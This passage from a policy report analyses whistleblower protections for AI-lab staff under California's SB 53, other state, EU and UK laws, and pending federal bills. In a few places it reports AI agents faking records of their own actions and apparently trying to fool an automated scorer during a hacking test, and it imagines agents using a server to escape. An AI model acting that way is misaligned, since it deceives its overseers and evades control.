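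| Belief required | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable cause to believe |
| Anonymous company channel | Covered employees, and possibly others | Covered employees |
| Press or public | Not protected | Not protected |

The "reasonable cause to believe" standard is fairly generous, because workers can turn out to be wrong as long as a sensible person with the same information could have believed the report. Whistleblowers need only reasonable grounds for believing that a risk is foreseeable and material, so Luskin (2025) overstates the burden in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* by suggesting that they would have to show that it is. A reasonable belief that a model could injure more than 50 people in one incident is still much harder to support than a belief that something is dangerous.

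It is unclear who counts as a covered employee. LawAI says a broad reading could include anyone partly responsible for information security, because protecting weights is part of managing the risk of an incident. A narrow reading could include only the few members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risk. LawAI thinks most staff whose work relates to safety are probably covered, while Luskin emphasises how many would be left out. A court may have to decide. Until then, the uncertainty will probably discourage reports from people who may not be covered, such as an engineer who runs tests but has no safety title.

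The list of recipients also omits the Office of Emergency Services, so a covered employee can't rely on the new protection when reporting a danger there, even though companies send their incident reports to that office. The Act doesn't define "federal authority," which may not include members of Congress. The "attorney general" on the list is California's, since the Act elsewhere requires the attorney general to report to the state legislature and governor, though Luskin wonders whether the term means the federal one.

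SB 53 also bars a frontier developer from making or enforcing an agreement that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report, so a confidentiality clause can no longer stop such a report to the attorney general. It cannot sign a contract that stops a covered employee from reporting a breach under section 1102.5. The company must tell covered employees about their rights, with a notice at work or in writing once a year.

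### The anonymous channel

Large developers must give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for anonymously reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53. The company must update the person who reports every month on the investigation and on what it has done. It must also share the reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it does not have to show a report to an officer or director accused in it.

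OpenAI's own policy set no deadline for reviewing safety concerns, so a monthly update is an improvement for the staff entitled to one. The quarterly rule also makes it harder for executives to keep a serious complaint from the board. But SB 53 does not say who should run the channel. LawAI points out that a company could hand it to its own lawyers or to an executive who might be the subject of a complaint, and that nothing explicitly forbids the company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter.

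An employee can use the channel if they believe in good faith that the information shows a danger or breach, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause to believe it. Someone with an honest but poorly supported fear can therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and punishes them. This is a strange result for a system meant to bring in early warnings, which are often poorly supported.

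LawAI also criticises the outside reporting routes for not guaranteeing confidentiality. The new provisions don't guarantee it, but covered employees can use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the state must keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during its initial review. Reports from covered employees are also exempt from the public records law. The protection is incomplete, especially once an investigation begins and the company can guess who called.

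### What happens after retaliation

A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons without the report. California's general whistleblower law has the same rule.

The Act's strongest protection is temporary court orders. An employee can ask a court to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and the court must grant suitable relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. The court must consider whether refusing would discourage colleagues from speaking up, and an appeal does not suspend its order. A dismissed researcher might return to work within weeks rather than years. However, the order cannot stop the company from disciplining or dismissing someone for conduct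 unrelated to the retaliation claim, and a company accused of retaliation will usually say it acted because of such conduct.

An employee who wins a case under SB 53 can recover reasonable legal fees. The Act does not mention back pay, compensation or punitive damages, and Luskin expects expensive legal arguments over which of these are available. LawAI, by contrast, assumes that the Labor Code's ordinary remedies, including damages, apply. The Act does not replace other claims. Luskin notes that employees in California can already sue over a dismissal that violates public policy, without meeting any of SB 53's thresholds. SB 53 does not prevent a contract from requiring private arbitration.

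SB 53 did not create a new fine for retaliation, but section 1102.5 already carries a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for counting as large, that is 0.002% of annual revenue. SB 53's million-dollar penalty applies to breaches such as an unreported incident or a misleading statement, so a company could be fined a hundred times as much for hiding an accident as for retaliating against the employee who revealed it. Even the $10,000 penalty may not apply when a covered employee reports a danger but no violation of law, because section 1102.5 covers reports of lawbreaking. The cost of losing a lawsuit is therefore a much larger deterrent than the fine.

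### How the bill changed

Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, had earlier proposed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047. It would have required AI companies to be able to shut down a dangerous model and to hire outside auditors, and it included whistleblower protections. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of academics and policy experts to suggest an alternative.

SB 53 was mainly a whistleblower bill when the state Senate passed it on 28 May 2025, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). The Assembly later added the duties on companies, and its amendments of 5 September gave the Act its final form. The Assembly committee listed the changes lawmakers had made to address opponents' concerns.

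| Provision | Earlier version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors | Protected as whistleblowers | Not protected |
| Revenue of a large developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Critical safety incidents | Some kinds did not require actual harm | All but deception require actual harm |
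| Risk assessments for internal use | Subject to public disclosure | Confidential summaries to the state |
| False statements | Banned | Banned unless reasonable and made in good faith |

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic supported the bill throughout the final stage, arguing that it would turn the leading companies' voluntary practices into binding duties and stop competitors from abandoning them. Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, said they would oppose the bill unless lawmakers amended it further.

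The removal of contractors from the bill's protections was among the most important changes for whistleblowing. AI companies often hire outsiders to attack their models and look for dangers, and some contractors work at a lab for years. SB 53 does not protect employees of independent testing organisations either. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that these testers are best placed to oversee a lab because they have fewer conflicts of interest, yet a non-disclosure agreement can stop them from reporting a risk to a regulator. They think a good lawyer might persuade a court that some contractors are effectively employees, but few contractors would want to rely on that.

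### The argument for a narrower law

The business groups wanted whistleblower protection to depend on whether the reported conduct was illegal. In a letter that the Assembly committee reproduced, they argued that a legal test would make it clear to employers and employees when protection applies, and that researchers working on something new will often disagree about what is risky. If every disagreement could become a protected report, a company might find it hard to manage staff who objected to its research plans. The groups also argued that California's existing law was strong enough and that one industry should not have its own rules.

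It's true that AI researchers disagree widely about these risks. But SB 53 responds mostly by setting a very high threshold, which is also unclear. A worker can more easily check whether the company published a required document than whether a model could injure 51 people. The experts Newsom had appointed warned that releasing a model in violation of a company's safety policy might break no law, and advised lawmakers to consider protecting good-faith reports of a wider range of risks. SB 53 followed part of this advice by making a large developer's framework legally binding.

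There is also a practical case for limiting danger reports to covered employees. LawAI accepts that staff whose job is to deal with these risks are likely to make better-informed reports. Officials with little AI expertise could also struggle if every worried employee sent them a forecast. But other employees can come across risks too. An engineer repairing a server, for example, could be the first to see that agents are using it to escape.

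Critics have focused mostly on danger reports, where the Act is weakest. Luskin thinks the conditions on these reports make the law nearly unusable for whistleblowers, and Gantt calls it a step in the right direction that does not go far enough. Both prefer a pending federal bill that would protect contractors and have no death or damage threshold. Their criticism applies much less to reports of a breach. An employee who finds that a large developer has ignored its own framework does not need to be a covered employee or foresee any deaths to be protected, but the extent of that protection depends on what the company chose to promise.

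### Who acts on a report

Under SB 53, a covered employee could correctly report a catastrophic danger, with full legal protection, to officials who may be unable to make the company fix it. LawAI finds that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established responsibility for these risks.

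Ganz and Koch add that the Act puts too much of the burden on employees. A company must report some incidents after they happen but need not tell the state about a specific danger it has just discovered, so an employee may have to risk their career to report it. Ganz and Koch hope the Office of Emergency Services will require detailed risk assessments from the labs. The Act gives limited support for this, because it requires the office to set up a way to submit summaries and lets each company decide on a reasonable schedule.

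A lack of expertise may be a bigger obstacle than a lack of legal powers. In a survey by AIWI, Koch's organisation, every lab employee who responded had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. Ganz and Koch do not say how many people responded, so the unanimity may not mean much. They report that the attorney general's office had announced it was hiring an AI expert.

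### The first year

The Hugging Face attack was the first serious test of the law's reporting duties, and the state concluded they did not apply. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson later said the law was "not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

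Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident clearly did not fit, as nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth, deception, was a closer fit. METR found that some agents had faked entries in the records of their own actions during a test of hacking, not deception. In the remarks Mission Local reported, Snow did not explain why this fell short. One possible reason is that the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer more than OpenAI's staff. Another is that the attack did not show a materially increased catastrophic risk, but that would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of it as a warning shot.

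Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Wiener said his vetoed bill would have covered the attack. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was always meant to change as threats changed.

OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, notes that no other major lab had called for changes. OpenAI proposed that developers be required to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* calls this a reversal because OpenAI opposed the bill in 2024, though the bill before the legislature that year was SB 1047. The proposal would help whistleblowers more than a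 wider duty to report accidents would, because failing to do this monitoring would itself break the law, and any employee could report it without having to predict a catastrophe.

The legislature has not yet acted on the request. *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, a law firm's review of the 2026 session published on Mondaq, lists two new laws on independent AI auditors and verifiers among its notable bills, but no amendment to SB 53. At a second hearing on 27 October, Bauer-Kahan promised a package of AI safety bills for the next session, according to *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026). Newsom had ordered state agencies in September to develop their own recommendations.

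Some of the Act's defenders also support changes. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends the basic design. The Act lets companies choose their safety practices and makes them disclose evidence, so that lawmakers can learn about fast-moving risks before imposing detailed rules. But the paper also calls for California to make sure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. In August, the public learned the details of the worst incident so far from OpenAI and investigators it had invited, rather than through the Act, which was designed to provide them.

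On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under older laws, alleging that it had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, but none under SB 53. Bonta had already subpoenaed the company in September, and his office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about other incidents.

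The suit may help some potential whistleblowers more than SB 53's provisions do. Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who gives a government agency information that they reasonably believe reveals a breach of law, and employees can more easily show that their belief is reasonable when the attorney general alleges the same breach. The protection would still not cover contractors or anyone who gave the same information to a reporter.

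There are no public figures yet on how many employees have used the new protections. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual account of covered employees' reports, and the Office of Emergency Services must publish one on critical safety incidents. Both accounts must be anonymised and aggregated, and because the law covers so few companies, officials may have to leave out most of the details that would show whether the reports led to anything.

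## What do other laws and pending bills add?

SB 53 and California's labour code protect people who work in California, but Google DeepMind is based in London, and most of the leading labs have staff in New York and Europe. Even in California, these laws do little for contractors, or for most employees who want to report a danger when no law has been broken. Other laws in force fill some of these gaps for workers in certain places or with certain kinds of evidence. A bill in Congress would fill more, but Congress had not passed it by early December 2026.

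### Why there is no general federal law

Congress has made exceptions to at-will employment one industry at a time, often after a scandal. As Sayidali and colleagues note, the Enron fraud led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the 2008 financial crisis led to the Dodd-Frank Act. AI has had no disaster on that scale, and it has no federal regulator whose founding statute might have included a whistleblower clause.

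A worker's protection therefore depends more on the industry than on the size of the danger. The Federal Railroad Safety Act, one of LawAI's examples, protects railway workers who report hazardous conditions. No equivalent law covers a tester who finds that a model can help someone make a weapon. The Occupational Safety and Health Act applies to most private employers, including AI labs, but it protects complaints about hazards to people at work, not to the public. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only when federal employees make them.

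Another federal statute protects employees of government contractors, including when they report a substantial and specific danger. Several labs sell to the government, so their staff might try to use it. A company would probably argue that the statute covers work done under the contract, not the company's own research. In 2026 the House took up a bill, printed in the Congressional Record, that would protect contractors' staff when a federal official orders the reprisal, which is a different kind of case.

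### Lies to investors, and trade secrets

Sarbanes-Oxley bars publicly traded companies, such as Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, from retaliating against employees who report shareholder fraud or violations of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules. Dodd-Frank also covers staff at private companies, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) that it protects only people who have reported to the SEC. They can recover double back pay if their employer retaliates, and if their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays them 10 to 30% of the money it collects.

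Securities laws apply when a lab deceives investors. If a lab raising money told investors that it monitored all its high-risk tests, an employee who knew this was false could report it to the SEC, even if no test had ever gone wrong. If the lab had told investors nothing about monitoring, the SEC would probably have no case. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes SEC charges against two investment advisers for exaggerating their use of AI. It also points to the False Claims Act, which lets a worker sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep a share of the money recovered. A lab that lied about safety to win a federal contract might be liable under that act.

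Rule 21F-17, the SEC rule behind the 2024 complaint about OpenAI's exit agreements, protects only reports to the SEC. A contract that stops someone from warning another agency about a dangerous model does not violate the rule.

Trade-secret law also protects people who report lawbreaking better than people who warn of lawful dangers. The federal immunity for revealing a trade secret to an official or a lawyer does not cover such warnings, so employees who disclose secrets in them risk a lawsuit or even criminal charges. Even when the immunity applies, it does not stop the company from dismissing the employee.

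### New York and Illinois

New York has a stronger general law than California for reports of danger. Since 2022, section 740 of its Labor Law has protected workers who report something they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It covers current and former employees and individual independent contractors. It protects reports to a supervisor or a public body, but not to journalists. Before going to a public body, a worker must make a good-faith effort to tell the employer, unless an exception applies, such as an imminent and serious danger. A worker who wins can get reinstatement, back pay and legal fees, and the employer may have to pay a penalty of up to $10,000.

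The RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has no whistleblower section of its own, but it requires large developers to follow published safety plans and report serious incidents. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects an employee who reports a breach of those duties.

Illinois's general whistleblower law, like New York's, covers warnings of danger, although Sayidali and colleagues call New York the exception among the states. LawAI explains that the Illinois law requires only a good-faith belief. This is easier to show than a reasonable belief because an honest employee can meet the standard with weak evidence. Illinois also enacted a frontier AI statute, SB 315, in 2026. Because the general law already covers dangers, the new statute matters to whistleblowers mostly because it creates duties that a lab could break.

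These laws matter less than their wording suggests, because most of the people who run the labs' riskiest tests work elsewhere. A researcher in OpenAI's New York office who learns of an unmonitored test in San Francisco would have a good argument for protection under section 740 of New York's Labor Law, but the colleague running the test would have to rely on California's rules.

### Europe

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The article has been in effect since 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained its powers to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The delays the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and did not affect Article 87.

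The directive covers far more people than SB 53. It protects employees, contractors, shareholders, volunteers, unpaid trainees and job applicants who learn of a breach through their work, as well as colleagues who help them. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, and they may report inside the company or go straight to the authorities. If they claim retaliation, they have to show only that they made a report and that the employer then treated them badly, and the employer must prove that it had other, justified reasons. Contracts cannot waive these rights.

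People who go to the press can also have protection, which no American law discussed here gives them. The directive protects a public disclosure in these circumstances:

- The worker reported to the authorities, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody took appropriate action within three months, or six in complicated cases.
- The worker reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
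- The worker reasonably believes that reporting to the authorities would bring retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

The protection still depends on a breach, although the directive's definition includes conduct that defeats the purpose of an EU law without strictly violating it. This seriously limits protection for reports about internal use, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and most of its duties for general-purpose models concern those that companies supply in the EU. Testing a research prototype that a lab never meant to sell may break no rule, however dangerous the test. The Act does require companies to protect models that pose a systemic risk, so an employee could report poor security for the weights of such a model if it is on sale in Europe.

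In November 2025 the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, opened an online tool for reporting breaches. People can write in any official EU language and stay anonymous, and the office can send them questions and updates through it. Someone in San Francisco can use the tool too. But national governments put the directive into effect through their own laws, and an American court would probably not apply French or Irish employment law to a dismissal in California. Reporting through the tool is therefore safe for anyone who stays anonymous, but riskier for an American employee whose identity comes out.

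The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models asks companies to tell staff about their whistleblowing policies every year and not to retaliate against workers who inform the authorities about systemic risks. That protection covers more than breaches of law, but the code binds only the companies that signed it, and Meta refused to sign.

Britain left the EU before the directive took effect, but its own law protects whistleblowers well and matters a great deal to Google DeepMind. Under the Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998, workers can report a breach of a legal duty or a danger to anyone's health or safety if they reasonably believe the report is in the public interest. The danger need not break a law or reach a threshold of deaths. The act can also protect reports to the press under strict conditions, and it cancels any contract term that would prevent a protected report.

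### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five other senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of any business. It sets no minimum for computing power or revenue, so it would protect staff at a small start-up as well as at OpenAI.

They could report three kinds of problem. The first is a violation of federal law in developing, deploying or using AI. The second is a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology. An employee in Leopold Aschenbrenner's position, worried about foreign governments stealing model weights, would not need to show that anyone had broken a law or that the public was in danger. The third and most important is a company's failure to deal properly with a "substantial and specific danger",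 whether it threatens the public's health and safety or the country's security. This category covers internal use, and its threshold is much lower than SB 53's 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The "substantial and specific" standard still excludes many warnings. It has applied to federal employees for decades. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A warning that a certain kind of test can reach the internet is strong on all three factors. A warning that AI may kill everyone within ten years describes an enormous harm, but a court might find it too vague about likelihood and timing.

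Another difficulty is that the clause protects reports of a bad response to a danger, but not reports of the danger alone. An engineer who tells her manager about a new hazard the day she discovers it has no bad response to report yet, so she may not be protected. A court might read the clause broadly, since the Act also protects workers who are reasonably mistaken, but lawmakers could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself.

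Workers could go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with power to fix the problem. The press is not on this list. Members of Congress are a useful addition because SB 53 may not include them.

A worker who suffers retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor. If the department did not decide within 180 days, the worker could seek a jury trial in federal court. A worker who won would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, compensation and legal fees. The burden of proof would follow an airline safety law, which shifts it to the employer much as California's law does. Workers could not sign away these rights or be forced into private arbitration first.

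Legal 500 notes that the bill allows up to six years to bring a claim, but that figure could mislead workers. They would first have to complain to the Department of Labor, and the bill borrows its procedure from the airline law, which allows only 90 days for that complaint.

Outside lawyers mostly like the bill. LawAI found that it met almost all the criteria in LawAI's guide to drafting such laws, and OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* argues that it also safeguards employers' legitimate interests. But two advocates who want the bill passed are among its critics in Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues' *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026). They warn that it may leave out evaluators whom a lab hires through another company, and employees who report breaches of state law. The second omission would matter because the laws that most directly govern frontier models are state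 laws. To be protected under the bill, an employee who told the FBI that a lab had broken its SB 53 framework would also have to show a substantial danger. Otherwise, the employee would have to rely on California's law.

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote in support of the bill to the chairman of the Senate's health and labour committee, which has jurisdiction over it. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending in November. If Congress does not pass it before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

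### The defence bill

In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They describe the amendment as stronger because it covers contractors, but the bill Grassley introduced in 2025 already covered them.

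*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate's version had cleared committee. The two chambers then had to agree on one text. *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (Legal 500, 2026) predicted hard bargaining over total military spending and possible action against Iran. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that the technology fight over the unfinished bill was about chip exports to China. A whistleblower amendment would cost little, and few lawmakers have a reason to oppose it openly, but it has to compete with these issues for attention.

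### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

The House's main AI safety bill no longer includes the whistleblower protections that were in its original draft. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, with a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers. They later split up the draft, and Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that its safety provisions went into the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced on 23 July.

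The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists nine sections, none of which protects whistleblowers. Obernolte also sponsors the House version of Grassley's bill, so he may not have wanted to duplicate its protections. If so, lab staff depend on both bills passing.

The FRONTIER Act would still help people who want to report something. Anyone could confidentially report a critical safety incident to a new official in the Commerce Department, though the official would be required to review only those reports that came from developers. The bill defines an incident more broadly than California does, since losing control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to. An employee who saw a company miss that deadline would have a clear breach of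 federal law to report. Unlike the officials who receive danger reports in California, the commerce secretary could order a company to suspend internal use of a model if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Protection against retaliation is missing. An engineer in San Francisco who reported a missed deadline could rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers breaches of federal law, but an engineer in a state with a weaker law might have no protection.

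Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and the draft became public on 16 October. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists whistleblower protection among the duties it would place on developers. Neither that summary nor the Reuters report in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* explains whom it would protect, what they could report or what they could recover. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. However, the draft would include whistleblower protection, which the FRONTIER Act does not. The draft's duties would probably apply only to the largest companies, as in the policy framework that Anthropic published in June, whereas Grassley's bill would apply to every employer.

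### What preemption would replace

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The federal law can set a minimum standard that states may exceed, or it can bar them from going further. Grassley's bill contains no preemption clause, and a worker in California or New York could use it alongside state law.

The June draft in the House would have blocked state laws on how AI models are built for three years. Its sponsors said that standards on whistleblowers, among other things, "belong and can be better implemented at the federal level" (Roll Call, 2026). Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum.

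The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office says the clause targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The Act would preserve laws that apply to businesses in general, which should include California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740.

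A federal law can weaken protection for whistleblowers without mentioning them, because an employee who reports a breach needs both a rule against retaliation and a duty that the company has broken. The FRONTIER Act would probably leave the state rules against retaliation alone and replace the state duties with federal ones, including a duty to follow a published safety framework. A California employee could still report a breach of that framework under section 1102.5. It is less clear whether SB 53's special protections for reports of danger and its anonymous channels would survive. They are obligations on AI developers, but they do not obviously fall under transparency, audits or incident reporting, so a court might have to decide whether the Act overrides them.

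A bill that removed state duties and put nothing in their place would do much more harm. The signatories of a December 2025 coalition letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) strongly supported Grassley's bill but refused to accept it in exchange for sweeping preemption. They argued that whistleblowers would be reporting things that were no longer violations, to authorities with nothing to enforce. This argument is persuasive for reports of a breach but less so for reports of a danger. Grassley's bill would protect reports of a danger whatever happened to state AI laws, though the officials who received them might still lack the power to act.

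On 19 November Trahan released an outline of the latest version of the FRONTIER Act, which would now let state laws stand if they are more protective than the Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of November, and Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. After criticism, the company told The Next Web that this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

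Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November and take over in January. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects them to push for frontier safety rules but thinks divided government makes any law uncertain. Democrats will also have only 56 senators, and most bills need 60 votes.

### Three gaps in the bills

Sayidali and colleagues support the federal proposals but find that they neglect some of the ways in which labs keep people quiet.

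The bills would make a confidentiality agreement unenforceable against a whistleblower, but would not punish a company for writing one. A researcher who is still deciding whether to speak may not know that the agreement is unenforceable, or may fear the cost of proving it. In March 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that sweeping agreements discourage reports for this reason. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 makes the agreement itself an offence. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty. Sayidali and colleagues want a similar rule for AI. It would be an improvement but would not end the practice, since companies still write such agreements after more than a decade of the SEC rule.

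The bills protect only people whom the company pays, so they also omit outside testers. Academics and volunteers find some of the flaws in AI models, and a lab that dislikes their findings can close their accounts or sue them. This gap is harder to close, because a lab has to be able to cut off someone who is abusing a model, and that person could claim to be a whistleblower. Staff at organisations such as METR have a related problem under Grassley's bill. The lab they assess is not their employer, so the ban on retaliation would not clearly bind it.

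The bills do not state whether cancelling a worker's shares counts as retaliation. Suppose a researcher with a salary of $300,000 and $1 million a year in vesting shares wins a case two years after being dismissed. Double back pay would be $1.2 million if it covers only salary, and $5.2 million if it also covers the shares. Grassley's bill forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", which a court could apply to shares that a former employee still holds, but a sentence that addressed equity directly would avoid long disputes.

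That sentence would not have helped Daniel Kokotajlo, because the bill forbids only punishment for a report, and OpenAI threatened his shares before he had reported anything. A rule against imposing non-disparagement agreements would have protected him. Lawmakers need to close both gaps to prevent a repeat.

Another problem is that the bill protects "any lawful act" of reporting, while the federal immunity for revealing trade secrets covers only suspected violations of law. A company could argue that an employee who gave Congress secret test results about a danger that broke no law had not acted lawfully. The argument might fail, but lawmakers could rule it out by extending the immunity to cover the same reports as the bill.

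### What opponents object to

AI companies have warned that whistleblower laws could expose trade secrets. Grassley's bill largely addresses this concern because it would protect only reports made to officials or to people inside the company. It would not protect someone who posted a training method online or took it to a rival. A congressional office or small agency could still leak the information, but that risk applies to every kind of secret that companies already have to give the government.

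California's business groups also objected that SB 53's "danger" test is too uncertain when experts disagree. The objection is stronger against the federal bill, which has a lower threshold. Sayidali and colleagues reply that federal courts have applied the same test for decades without requiring a catastrophe. But those courts dealt mostly with government work, where officials already knew the hazards fairly well, so judges would have less to guide them on AI.

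In Washington, the industry has mainly pushed for uniform rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers all state AI laws, so it is weak evidence about the cost of whistleblower protection, which is probably close to zero for a company that does not retaliate. According to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, CCIA president Matt Schruers said at a debate on 1 December that the real question was whether the country had a "harmonized national approach". A national whistleblower law would come closer to that than the present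 patchwork does.

In a February 2026 letter, the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state frontier AI bill that would have let whistleblowers sue, and called the bill "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The White House objected to the whole bill, so the letter is weak evidence of what the administration thinks about whistleblowers. The sponsor, Republican Doug Fiefia, plans to try again in 2027.

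### The White House Accord

The commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 are voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow. Those undertakings don't cover how a company treats an employee who complains. Because the accord is not law, even an explicit promise in it to protect whistleblowers would not give anyone a right to sue.

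Staff could also take concerns to the auditors. But a private auditor is not a government agency, a supervisor or a member of Congress, so neither California's general law nor Grassley's bill would clearly protect staff who report to one.

### Side by side

The table gives the position on 5 December 2026.

| Law or proposal | Who is covered | What they may report, and to whom | Remedy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
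| Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank | Staff of listed companies; others once they report to the SEC | Fraud on investors and breaches of SEC rules, to the SEC; also internally at listed companies | Reinstatement and back pay, doubled under Dodd-Frank; possible award | In force |
| Federal trade-secret immunity | Anyone | Suspected breach of law, in confidence to an official or a lawyer | Immunity from trade-secret claims, but not from dismissal | In force |
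| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Breach of law or substantial and specific danger, to a supervisor or public body | Reinstatement, back pay, legal fees | In force; RAISE Act duties start 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois whistleblower law | All employees in the state | Breach of law or substantial and specific danger, internally or to an agency | Reinstatement, back pay, damages | In force |
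| EU Whistleblower Directive, through the AI Act | Workers, contractors, volunteers, applicants and helpers | Breach of the AI Act, internally or to authorities; to the public under conditions | Set by national law; employer must justify its treatment of the worker | Applies to the AI Act since 2 August 2026 |
| British whistleblower law | Workers | Breach of a legal duty or danger to health or safety, internally or to a regulator; to the press under strict conditions | Compensation | In force |
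| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors of any employer | Breach of federal law, security lapse, or poor response to a substantial and specific danger; internally, to agencies or to Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal fees | Pending in the Senate; lapses on 3 January 2027 |
| Amendment to the defence bill | Nearly the same | Nearly the same | Nearly the same | Proposed; final defence bill not agreed |
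| FRONTIER Act | No protection from retaliation | Anyone may report an incident to the Commerce Department | None for whistleblowers | In a House committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
| Anthropic's draft | Not public | Not public | Not public | Never introduced; Anthropic is revising it |
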